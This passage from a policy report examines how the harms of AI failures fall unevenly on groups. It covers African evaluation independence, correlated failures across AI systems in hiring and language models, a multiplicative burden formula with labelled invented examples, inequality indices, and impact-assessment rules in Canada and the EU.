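| Dependent innovation | African teams | Outsiders, or the project ran no models | 5 |
| Constrained independence | African teams | African teams, at least in part | 3 |

Only two of the twelve gave African evaluators a high degree of independence, meaning that they could largely choose what to test, run the tests, publish the results and continue the work. In both, the evaluators controlled their own resources as well as the design. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between resources and independence is partly true by definition, because they count being able to run tests as part of independence. Their more informative finding is that teams that controlled only the design never had more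 than partial independence.

A lack of expensive hardware isn't always the obstacle. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation with one of the two most independent projects, needed only about 20 hours on advanced chips for a study of speech recognition. A Spanish-led study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, but African institutions neither designed the study nor did the analysis. A more widespread problem was that all twelve projects relied on temporary resources, such as grants or free credits from AI companies, so a team might be unable to repeat its test when a developer released a new model.

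Kenya took part in the joint government test of ten languages without controlling how it was run. Kenyan staff labelled the models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis of them. Singapore ran the models for every language, wrote the labelling instructions and built the tool that calculated the results, though the institutes discussed the categories of harm together. In a later joint test of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, Kenya contributed tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but it still has no documented role in running models.

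Local control could affect the burden of AI failures because local evaluators know which dangers to look for and can repeat a test to catch failures introduced by an update. But the framework describes who has authority and doesn't measure harm. In the test of agents, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which fits the worry that outsiders' tools work worst for those with the least control over them. The earlier test fits this worry less well, because the AI judge's ratings differed from human reviewers' ratings much less often in Kiswahili than in Japanese.

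### Weak oversight or poverty?

Institutions with weak oversight often serve poor people, so poverty could explain some of the harm that seems to come from weak oversight. Suppose that, in the two benefit offices, an uncorrected error does three times as much harm to a poor claimant as to a better-off one. If the badly run office serves poor claimants and the well-run office serves better-off ones, the poor claimants suffer 48 × 3 = 144 times as much harm. An analyst who saw only the totals couldn't tell how much of that difference came from oversight and how much from poverty. To separate the two, the analyst would also need data from a well-run office with poor claimants or a badly run one with better-off claimants.

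Statistical adjustment is a partial substitute for such a comparison. Richwine and colleagues compared US hospitals while holding constant characteristics such as size, profit margins and the deprivation of the surrounding area. Hospitals in larger systems were 24 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than independent ones, while hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were 6 points less likely to use it than those elsewhere. How a hospital is organised seems to matter more than local poverty. But this result is about the use of AI, and the testing rates in the earlier table are unadjusted. Adjusting can also hide some of the effect of poverty. If hospitals in poor areas can't afford to test because their patients bring in little money, holding profit margins constant removes that effect from the estimate.

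Poverty and a lack of capacity don't always go together in the court and country evidence. Cohen-Sasson used fee waivers as a sign of financial hardship among people without lawyers. Waivers appeared in 27.3% of complaints with signs of AI and 24.4% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Of the ten members of the joint testing network, only Kenya and Canada had no documented role in running models. Canada is rich, so national income can't be the whole explanation, though Canada may have preferred other work.

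Welfare provides the best evidence that oversight has an effect separate from recipients' poverty. Australia stopped using income averaging to create new debts in 2019, although benefit recipients were no richer than before. In Michigan, fraud findings were wrong about half as often when staff had some involvement, although all the claimants had sought unemployment benefits. The Michigan comparison is weaker because staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Poverty still affected how much damage each wrong debt did.

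An agency could separate the two effects more reliably by randomly assigning some flagged claims to a full human review before any payment stops and handling the rest as usual. The difference in uncorrected errors between the two groups would show the effect of the review. Within each group, the agency could then compare the resulting debts, evictions and missed payments for poorer and better-off claimants, which would show how much more harm an error does to people with less money.

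## When several systems fail the same people

Two groups of AI systems with the same average failure rate can do very different amounts of harm, depending on whether the systems in each group fail the same people or different ones. Suppose ten people each use ten systems, and each system fails one person. That makes ten failures in 100 uses. If each system fails a different person, everyone still gets nine good results, but if they all fail the same person, that person gets none.

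Whether failures fall on the same people matters most when a person needs only one system to work. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, imagine three companies that each wrongly reject two of ten excellent candidates. If all three reject the same two, those two get no job. If they reject six different candidates, every candidate is still accepted by at least two companies. Each company's error rate is 20% in both cases. But when a single failure does serious harm, as a wrongful arrest does, spreading failures among more people is no improvement.

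Systemic failure occurs when every system a person depends on fails them. They then lose the usual way around a bad result, which is to try another bank, chatbot or doctor.

### Measuring the overlap

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of how far failures overlap:

Ratio = observed share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if failures were independent

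The expected share of people whom every system fails is the systems' failure rates multiplied together. If three systems each fail 10% of people, the expected share is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. If all three actually fail the same 2% of people, the ratio of the actual share to the expected share is 20. Among 100,000 people, 2,000 would have no working system instead of 100. A ratio of 1 means that the overlap is what chance would produce, and a ratio below 1 means that the systems tend to make up for each other's failures.

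Dividing by the expected share keeps inaccurate systems from looking coordinated just because they fail many people. But it also makes the ratio hard to compare between accurate and inaccurate systems. If three systems each fail 10% of people, the ratio can reach 100 when they all fail the same people. If each fails 50%, the ratio can't exceed 4, because the expected share is already 12.5%. An evaluator should therefore report both the ratio and the share of people whom every system fails.

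Comparing pairs of systems isn't enough. Suppose there are four people and three systems, and each system fails two people:

| | Fails | Also fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Overlap on one person** | | |
| System A | Ana | Ben |
| System B | Ana | Carl |
| System C | Ana | Dina |
| **Overlap in pairs only** | | |
| System A | Ana | Ben |
| System B | Ben | Carl |
| System C | Ana | Carl |

In both halves of the table, every pair of systems shares exactly one failure. But in the top half all three systems fail Ana, while in the bottom half everyone has at least one system that works.

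To calculate this ratio, the evaluator therefore needs to know how each system treated each person. This requires linking records from several organisations, which privacy rules may forbid. A cumulative pollution score avoids this difficulty because it can add up the hazards in a neighbourhood without following any resident. Bommasani and colleagues offer a version of the ratio that uses only the failure rates of groups, but it may miss most of the problem. In their experiments with US census data, the ratio for individuals was consistently higher than the ratio for racial groups, which stayed close to 1. An audit by race would have found little sign that the models were repeatedly failing the same people.

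The researchers expected the failures of systems built from the same components to overlap more. Training models on the same people's data, rather than separate samples from the same population, generally raised the ratio, even though the error rates were almost identical. Building on the same foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks) had mixed effects. In one test with photographs of faces, the failures of models trained from scratch overlapped more than those of models adapted from a shared foundation model.

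### Commercial systems from 2020 to 2022

Toups and colleagues applied this approach to products from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. The products recognised emotions in faces, spoken commands, or positive and negative opinions in text. An earlier audit had run three systems for each task on a total of eleven datasets, once a year for three years. The table covers five of the datasets, with the last two columns calculated from the published failure rates:

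| Test data | Failure rates of the three systems | All three failed | Expected if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 3 |
| Spoken digits | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 5 |
| Facial expressions | 27.2%, 34.8%, 37.8% | 18.1% | 3.6% | 5 |
| Takeaway reviews | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 22 |
| Spoken commands | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% | 260 |

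The ratio was at least about 3 on all eleven datasets. It was largest for some of the most accurate systems, which all failed together only 1% of the time. The joint failure rate was often about half the best system's failure rate, so when the best system got something wrong, switching to one of the other two could have helped only about half the time. These figures are shares of recordings, pictures and texts, though, and the study didn't follow individual users.

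Improving one system did little to reduce the failures that all the systems shared. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's error rate on the takeaway reviews fell by 2.5 percentage points. Its system corrected its errors on 78 reviews that both competitors also got wrong, but made new errors on 78 others that both got wrong, so the number of joint failures didn't change. Across all the improvements in the study, cases that both other systems got wrong made up 27% of the errors a system could have fixed, but only 10% of those it did fix.

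The researchers also compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions with biopsy results. Both models failed on the same image more often than independent failures would predict when the skin was darkest (by 8.2 percentage points), and less often when it was lightest (by 1.5 points). A second AI opinion would therefore have been worth less to patients with dark skin. The dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models', but by a similar amount for every skin tone. Because the study tested only two models, from 2017 and 2020, it gives a reason to test current products but doesn't estimate how they perform.

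### Shared errors among language models

Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a separate leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, which would produce part of this agreement.

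Work from 2026 mostly supports this. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas calculations based on how often pairs of models failed together had predicted only about 2%. With so few joint failures, the true share could be from 3% to 8%, and a few errors in the answer key would noticeably change the measured share.

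Checking several models against each other gives less protection than it seems. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so systemic failure was rare by the strict definition. But a tenant who asked all 15 models and followed the majority would still get a wrong answer to about one question in six.

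The same problem affects the AI judges that evaluators use to find failures. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated among leading models from different providers (0.42) as among models within Google's Gemini family (0.40). If one judge accepts a harmful answer in Japanese, a second judge's agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is safe.

How much two models' errors overlap depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between the forecasting errors of Claude and Gemini, and an average of 0.77 among three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier work. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 different tasks, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12, although most of the other models were close to 0.9. An evaluator can't assume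 in advance whether two brands provide independent opinions.

All of these studies count questions, not people. They show that the conditions for systemic failure exist, but not which groups it affects.

### Are some cases hard for everyone?

Systems can fail the same people without sharing data, code or a supplier, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose three systems each fail 10% of people overall, but fail 35% of a hard-to-serve quarter of the population and 1.7% of everyone else. Suppose also that their failures are independent within each group. All three will still fail the same 1.1% or so of the population (0.25 × 0.35³), which is about 11 times the 0.1% expected if their failures were independent across the whole population.

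Toups and colleagues needed values close to these to reproduce their results from difficulty alone, and they considered such values extreme. Their other tests suggested that difficulty explained only part of the joint failures. Systems failed together more often on faces whose expression human labellers disagreed about, but they also failed together on some that nearly every labeller read the same way. Difficulty was a better explanation in the skin study. On images that both dermatologists diagnosed correctly, the two AI models' errors overlapped no more than chance would predict.

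Toups and colleagues reply that difficulty depends on who is judging it, and that a person whom every system fails is no better off if the case was hard. They are right about the harm, but the remedy still depends on the cause. Adding a system built differently should help if the failures overlap because of a shared supplier or dataset, but not if a recording is too noisy for anyone to understand.

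### One vendor, many employers

The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used one company, pymetrics, to screen applicants with online games. This is an "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The company used 555 models for 1,746 positions, so some positions shared a model. It also reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so even different models often had the same input data.

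Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any. At the average rejection rate of 41.8%, independent decisions would give about 3%, although the exact figure depends on which positions people chose. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten, 4% were rejected every time, also more than expected by chance. The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them, but applicants would have needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

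For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies with varied hiring methods. Total rejections were about as common as they would be if the companies had decided independently. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters designed the invented applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ways that many employers care about. The researchers also had no measure of applicants' quality, so they couldn't say how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

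The same records show how an average can hide failures in certain jobs. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But 10.6% of individual positions failed the rule for Black applicants, and those positions received a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

### Would more variety help?

A shared algorithm doesn't necessarily leave more people without a job. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models employers who want to fill a fixed number of openings but can only estimate each applicant's true value. With one shared algorithm, every employer sees the same estimate of an applicant. With separate algorithms, these estimates differ, and an applicant needs only one high estimate to get an offer. The same number of people find work in both cases because the number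 of jobs is the same.

Sharing an algorithm changes who gets hired and where. Applicants who score well with one employer then score well with all of them, get many offers and choose the job they like best. Applicants who find work are therefore happier with it on average. Separate algorithms help employers more, because the strongest applicants are almost certain to score well with at least one of them. They also favour people who are able to apply to many employers.

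Kim and colleagues found both sides of this trade-off when they had language models rate real résumés. If 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, using models chosen at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had made their choices independently, 0.3% would have got none. But when each firm had one job to fill, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all firms used the same model. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chances if firms shared a model, and raised them about sevenfold if firms chose at random.

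Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, also defend shared algorithms. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one in three chance of being left out, whether or not the employers share a ranking. They also argue that a shared algorithm need not reject the same people every year, since a good one responds to new qualifications and experience. They accept that a shared algorithm can lose information that several would have provided, and that it is more likely than several to shut out a whole group if every available algorithm is extremely biased against one group or another.

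This defence depends on a fixed number of places, so it suits jobs and university admissions but not most safety failures. If three diagnostic systems all miss one patient's cancer, no other patient gets a diagnosis as a result, and nobody gains when every chatbot gives a voter the wrong deadline. The harm in such cases is a net loss, and using more varied systems could reduce the number of people whom every system fails without taking anything from anyone else.

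### When repeated exclusion is wrong

It may be wrong for one algorithm to keep excluding the same person, even if the total number of people excluded stays the same. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) begin by arguing that a single arbitrary rejection usually wrongs nobody. For example, an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but applicants have no general right to a sensible hiring policy, and they can apply elsewhere.

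When the same arbitrary rule governs a large part of a sector, anyone it misjudges loses a wide range of opportunities. Creel and Hellman argue that a harm this large needs a justification, and that an arbitrary rule has none because it doesn't even serve the employers who use it. Such a rule could pass standard tests of fairness between groups and still misjudge the same individuals every time. Creel and Hellman therefore recommend breaking up the uniformity, for example by adding some randomness, instead of trying to remove every arbitrary criterion.

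Hedden and Raghavan's reply about the number of jobs doesn't fully answer this argument, which is about how much one person loses. But randomness only redistributes failures. Three systems that each fail ten out of 100 people produce 30 failures in total, whether or not they fail the same people. Spreading rejections around may be fair when employers are choosing among similar applicants, but a hospital shouldn't make its diagnoses more random.

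Creel and Hellman also make an exception for decisions in which people have a right to be judged on proper grounds, such as criminal trials. Benefit claims seem to belong in this category too, because the law sets out who is entitled to payment. If an agency wrongly accuses a claimant of fraud, the claimant has grounds for complaint without having to show that other systems made the same error.

Their argument also suggests that the strict definition of systemic failure is too narrow. Someone rejected by nine out of ten employers has lost most of the available opportunities but wouldn't count under that definition. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged this in 2022. An evaluator could address it by reporting how many people experience one failure, two failures, and so on.

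### When one error causes the next

Harm can also accumulate because one failure leads to another. Suppose a benefits system wrongly flags a claimant for fraud. The agency demands repayment, the debt damages the claimant's credit record, and a bank's system then refuses a loan. In the Dutch benefits case, suspicion of fraud likewise put claimants into debt.

The bank's system may share nothing with the agency's, and it may have judged the credit record correctly. But both bad outcomes fall on the same person, so the ratio would be high, just as it would be if both systems had the same flaw. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs to know the order of events and what would have happened without the first error. The bank would have approved the loan if the agency had cleared the claimant in time. By contrast, when three hiring models misjudge the same applicant, correcting one leaves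 the other two rejections in place.

A chain is therefore often easiest to stop at the start, with a quick appeal before the agency collects any money. People facing parallel failures need a working alternative, such as a differently built system or a person with the authority to overrule all the systems. Chains and parallel failures can also combine. According to the 2026 hiring study, repeated rejections can prolong unemployment, and long unemployment makes future interviews less likely, even at employers that have never used the algorithm.

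## Combining the parts into one estimate of burden

Multiplying the five parts of a burden gives a single figure, the harm that an average member of a group can expect from AI failures in a year:

Expected burden per person = exposure × failure rate × chance that a failure causes harm × severity × share not put right

This formula is a way to organise evidence, not an established standard for AI. It multiplies actual quantities, so a result twice as high means twice the harm, unlike in CalEnviroScreen, which multiplies scores built from percentile ranks. An analyst would apply the formula separately to each kind of failure, such as dangerous answers and needless refusals, and add the results.

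Severity has to be measured in some unit. *Incorporating concepts of inequality and inequity into health benefits analysis* (Levy, Chemerynski and Tuchmann, 2006) recommends weighting health outcomes by severity, for example in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. Quality-adjusted life years could work for a missed diagnosis, but they are hard to apply to a lost vote or a false accusation of fraud. In the example below, a severity of 1 means losing a day's pay.

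### A worked example

All the figures for these two groups are invented:

| | Group A | Group B | B ÷ A | Contribution to the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses per person per year | 200 | 80 | 0.4 | −46% |
| Failure rate | 1% | 3% | 3 | 56% |
| Chance that a failure causes harm | 2% | 5% | 2.5 | 46% |
| Severity | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 21% |
| Share not put right | 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 24% |
| **Burden** | **0.02** | **0.144** | **7.2** | **100%** |

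On average, a member of group A encounters 2 failures a year and a member of group B encounters 2.4. Group B therefore has only 1.2 times as many failures per person, but 7.2 times the burden. A member of A loses the equivalent of a day's pay every 50 years on average, and a member of B loses it every seven years.

Each contribution in the last column is the logarithm of that row's ratio divided by the logarithm of 7.2, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The contributions add up to 101% because of rounding. B's lower use offsets its higher chance of harm, since 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. The failure rate contributes most, but if it were equalised at 1%, B's burden would still be 0.048, or 2.4 times A's.

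### What the multiplication assumes

The formula is exact if the analyst calculates the failure rate from all of a group's actual uses, the chance of harm from the failures among those uses, and so on for each later factor. In practice, the figures would come from unrelated sources, such as a usage survey, a language test and an agency's appeal records. Multiplying them assumes that the factors are independent within the group.

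This assumption can easily fail. Suppose half the members of B use the system 150 times a year with a 5% failure rate, and the other half use it 10 times with a 1% failure rate. The averages are still 80 uses and 3%, so the formula gives 2.4 failures per person. The true average is (7.5 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 3.8. The result will also be too low if the most serious harms are the hardest to reverse. Splitting the group into more uniform subgroups reduces the error, if there is enough data for each.

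An average also can't show whether failures repeatedly hit the same people, which may do more damage than the same number spread widely.

### When a low burden is bad news

Now suppose that members of B use the system only 10 times a year, perhaps because it has served them badly. Their burden falls to 0.018, below A's 0.02, even though each use still carries 18 times as much expected harm for a member of B as for a member of A. Reporting burden per use as well as per person would show this difference.

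Neither figure shows what B has lost. At 80 uses a year and a 3% failure rate, a member of B got about 78 good results. At 10 uses, the same person gets fewer than 10. Each person has given up about 68 good results to avoid harm worth about an eighth of a day's pay. That is probably a bad trade if the system answers medical questions for people who rarely see a doctor. If the system is a fraud check that nobody chose, claimants usually gain from being checked less often.

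Subtracting benefits from burden would produce a single net figure, but thousands of small conveniences could then cancel out an eviction. The value of a lost use also depends on the alternative. Someone who gives up a chatbot and calls a free clinic may lose nothing. Mengesha and colleagues similarly argue that a full analysis of harm should subtract any harm that AI prevents by displacing other causes. Lost benefits therefore need a separate account of how many good results each group gets, how many people want to use the system but can't, and what they do instead.

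### Indices of inequality

A ratio is enough to compare two groups, but an analyst with twenty groups may want one number for how unequally the burden falls. Environmental health researchers have adapted such measures from the study of income.

The concentration index shows whether a burden falls mainly on the poor or the rich. The analyst ranks the groups from poorest to richest and calculates:

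Concentration index = (2 ÷ μ) × sum of (p × b × R) − 1

Here b is a group's burden per person, p is its share of the population, and μ is the average burden of the whole population. R is the group's rank, measured as the share of the population that is poorer than the group's midpoint. If A and B are the same size and B is poorer, R is 0.25 for B and 0.75 for A, and the average burden is 0.082:

(2 ÷ 0.082) × (0.5 × 0.144 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.75) − 1 = −0.378

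A negative index means that the poorer group carries more of the burden. For two groups of equal size, the index is 0.5 minus the poorer group's share of the total burden, which is 88% here, so it can't fall below −0.5. It can fall lower with more groups, so comparing indices based on different groupings is risky. When B's use falls to 10, the index rises to 0.026, which is close to perfect equality.

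Harper, Ruder and colleagues point out in *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* that the index needs groups with a natural order. It can therefore be used with income or education groups but not with language groups. The standard version also contains a hidden value judgement, because it gives the poorest person's burden a weight of 2, the middle person's 1 and the richest person's 0. An extended version lets the analyst change these weights.

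The Atkinson index doesn't need an order, and it makes the value judgement explicit through a number, ε, that expresses how much society dislikes inequality:

Atkinson index = 1 − [average of (b ÷ μ)^(1 − ε)]^(1 ÷ (1 − ε))

The Atkinson index runs from 0, for perfect equality, towards 1. Its formula takes a different form when ε is exactly 1. Levy and colleagues chose it over the other measures they reviewed because it falls whenever risk moves from a high-risk person to a lower-risk one, it can separate inequality between groups from inequality within them, and analysts can test different values of ε. For the same burdens in groups A and B, the index is 0.17 when ε is 0.5 and 0.57 when ε is 2, so a value means little by itself.

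The index is more useful for comparing options. Levy and colleagues made up an example with ten areas, where the people most sensitive to a pollutant lived in the least polluted areas, and compared ten ways of removing the same amount of exposure. Six of these options were worse than some alternative for both total health and equality, whatever the value of ε. The choice among the other four depended on how much total health the decision-maker would give up for equality.

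### A formula designed for income

Using the standard Atkinson formula for harm has a serious flaw. Economists designed it for income, where the worst-off people have the lowest values. With harm, they have the highest, so raising ε gives more weight to the better-off. Sheriff and Maguire (2020), in *Health Risk, Inequality Indexes, and Environmental Justice*, correct this by replacing ε with a negative number, β. They also recommend reporting the "equally distributed equivalent", which is the burden that would be just as bad as the actual distribution if everyone carried it:

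Equally distributed equivalent = [average of b^(1 − β)]^(1 ÷ (1 − β))

If β is −1, the equivalent for groups A and B is 0.103, compared with an average burden of 0.082. Someone who chooses this value would accept 25% more total harm to have it shared equally. If β is −2, the equivalent is 0.114, or 39% more. Data on AI failures can't show which value of β is right. As *Measuring Environmental Inequality* (2016) notes, the choice of measure depends on an underlying idea of social welfare.

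The equivalent also avoids the problem of levelling down. If A's burden rose to 0.144, the concentration index and the Atkinson index would both be zero, the value for perfect equality, even though total harm had risen by 76%. The equivalent would rise from 0.103 to 0.144, correctly reflecting the increase in harm.

Sheriff and Maguire prefer a variant based on absolute differences, partly because it ranks options the same way whether the analyst counts deaths or survivors. They applied it to an American rule limiting formaldehyde in wood products. Before the rule, the equivalent risk was 1.50 fatal cancers per million for people below the poverty line and 1.33 for those above it. The proposed limits lowered it by 0.073 for the first group and 0.055 for the second, which eased the worry that the rule would mainly help richer people who buy new furniture.

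Some AI researchers already use inequality indices, though not to estimate this kind of burden. *Fairboard* (2026) applies seven of them, including the Atkinson index, to how well healthcare models perform for different patients. The original formula suits this use because people want more good performance, just as they want more income. *AI Harmonics* proposes an index of how harms of differing severity are spread across stakeholders, and *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) applies related measures to the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Both rank kinds of harm rather than groups of people.

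### How the uncertainty multiplies

Each factor's uncertainty carries over into the estimate of burden. Mengesha and colleagues express uncertainty as a factor, u, so that the 95% interval runs from the estimate divided by u to the estimate multiplied by u. If the errors are independent, they combine like this:

ln u of the product = √[sum of (ln u)² for each factor]

Suppose an analyst knows the five factors for each group with the following accuracy, also invented:

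| Factor | Accurate to within a factor of | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1.2 | 2% |
| Failure rate | 1.3 | 4% |
| Chance that a failure causes harm | 3 | 66% |
| Severity | 2 | 26% |
| Share not put right | 1.2 | 2% |
| **Burden** | **3.9** | **100%** |

B's burden could then be from 0.037 to 0.56, and A's from 0.005 to 0.077. Comparing the groups involves ten uncertain figures, so the ratio of B's burden to A's, estimated at 7.2, could be as low as 1.1 or as high as 49. B is probably worse off, but the analyst can't say by how much.

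More testing of the AI system would hardly narrow the estimate of the ratio. Even if the analyst knew both failure rates exactly, the ratio could still be anywhere from 1.1 to 47. Estimating the chance of harm to within a factor of 1.5 would narrow the range far more, to between 2.1 and 25.

Errors that affect both groups equally cancel out of the ratio. If the analyst overrates the severity of every harm by 50%, both burdens are too high but the ratio is unaffected. Errors that push several factors in the same direction are more serious. If all five of B's factors were at their upper limits, its burden would be 11 times the estimate.

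The formula is more reliable for comparing remedies within one group. As long as the factors are independent, halving either B's failure rate or the share of harm that nobody puts right would halve B's burden. The agency could then choose the cheaper remedy without knowing the chance of harm or its severity.

### Which factors have usable data

The best data are on failure rates, especially on how they differ between languages. Data on exposure are rougher, except where a deployer counts its own decisions. Evidence on correction comes mainly from a few welfare scandals.

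The chance of harm and its severity have the weakest data, and in the example they account for over 90% of the uncertainty. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates the chance that an answer will harm a particular user on a scale from 1 to 7, separately from severity. For example, advising someone with no income to take on major debt gets a 7. The ratings can show which answers are riskier for which users, but they can't go into the formula because a 6 doesn't mean three times the risk of a 2. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades unsafe answers on four levels that combine severity with the likelihood of real-world harm, so an analyst who used those grades for severity would count the chance of harm twice.

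Following up on known failures would produce better figures. If a benefits agency traced 2,000 wrong decisions and found that 100 had caused harm, it would know the chance that a wrong decision causes harm to within a factor of about 1.2.

Filling the gap by assuming that everyone is equally vulnerable can make burdens look more equal than they are. If the analyst gave A and B the same chance of harm and the same severity, the ratio of their burdens would drop from 7.2 to 1.9. Levy and colleagues found the assumption of equal vulnerability in US regulatory analyses of air pollution, which also gave no breakdown of the benefits by group.

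It is better to report only what the data support. Levy and colleagues recommend measuring health risk where possible, exposure where it isn't, and pollutant concentrations as a last resort. The equivalent for AI would be to report the full burden if all five factors have data, failures per person if they don't, and failure rates alone as a last resort.

Measuring only one factor can still support a limited conclusion. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test of election information, chatbots failed 1.55 times as often in Spanish as in English. Spanish speakers would therefore have a lighter burden only if the product of the other four factors were less than 0.64 times the product for English speakers. Researchers could test this by measuring those factors.

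### One score or a table?

The main argument for a single score is that it includes the interactions between the factors. In the earlier table, B uses the system less than half as much as A but has seven times the burden, which a reader might not guess without the last row. Separate measures also become hard to follow as the number of groups grows. Twenty language groups make 190 pairs, and comparing each pair on five factors takes 950 comparisons. Harper, Ruder and colleagues warn that with so many comparisons, decision-makers may be unable to tell whether a policy reduces inequality overall. An agency with one budget also has to rank the groups, which it can do with a single score.

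A table is useful because groups with equal scores can have different problems. Members of a hypothetical group C use a system 400 times a year. It fails them 6% of the time, 3% of the failures cause harm, the severity is 1, and 20% of the harm is never put right. Their burden is 0.144, the same as B's. But a member of C meets 24 failures a year, ten times as many as a member of B, and gets most of the resulting harm corrected. C mainly needs a system that fails less often, while B also needs a way to get mistakes reversed.

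A table also lets people use the parts that have good data. August and colleagues note that people can use each CalEnviroScreen indicator separately when only one aspect of the burden matters. In *Alignment of Air Pollution Exposure Inequality Metrics with Environmental Justice and Equity*, Chambliss, La Frinere-Sandoval and colleagues (2024) recommend combining measures of who is most exposed with measures of who is most vulnerable, because each gives only a partial view. Harper, Ruder and colleagues observe that people don't need to agree on which measure is right if one policy comes out best on every reasonable measure.

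For AI, the table is better for now, because a score would depend mostly on guesses about the chance of harm. The table should give each group's value for each factor, with its range and source, and leave a blank where nobody has measured the value. Good results per person belong in a separate row. Once all five factors have data, the analyst can add the combined burden, with its range, as the last row.

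## How impact assessments could account for uneven harm

An impact assessment is a structured study of a system's likely effects, and the organisation that wants to use the system usually writes it before launch. The idea comes from environmental law, where the US National Environmental Policy Act has since 1970 required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. A city considering an AI fraud check needs a study like this because an index of existing burdens, such as CalEnviroScreen, can't predict the burdens a new system would add.

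By December 2026, Canada, the European Union and the US federal government had written impact assessments into their rules for AI, though the EU's requirement did not apply yet. Colorado had repealed its requirement before it took effect. None of these rules clearly requires an organisation to report how often a system fails each group of people.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada has required impact assessments since April 2019. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, reports that its employment and transportation agencies, veterans' department and federal police have completed them. Canada has no general AI law, but according to Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026), the assessments remain mandatory for federal departments.

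The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire about systems that make or support decisions about people. A department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publishes the final version. It updates the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions change. The 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and the percentage of those points a system scores determines its impact level, from level I (up to 25%) to level IV (above 75%). Another 41 questions, worth 75 points, cover precautions such as consultation, data quality and appeals. A department that earns at least 80% of those points may take 15% off its risk score.

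This deduction can change what the department has to do. Suppose a system scores 90 risk points, or 53%, which puts it in level III. With 60 points for precautions, its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which is level II. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, since amended, requires a human to make the final decision at levels III and IV. At level II, the system may decide alone, but at least one outside expert must have reviewed it.

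The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. On a risk question, not knowing therefore gets the same score as having no problem. A department that has never checked how its system performs for a minority could get a lower risk score than one that checked and found a fault.

The questionnaire covers some of the information needed to estimate burden, including effects on disadvantaged groups and on people's economic interests, whether a decision can be reversed, and how well the system performs for people with different identities. But the government's description doesn't mention clients' language or income, or other automated systems that affect the same people.

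### Europe's postponed assessment

The EU's AI Act puts the duty on the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI. So must deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. The assessment has to describe:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
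- how long and how often it will use it
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

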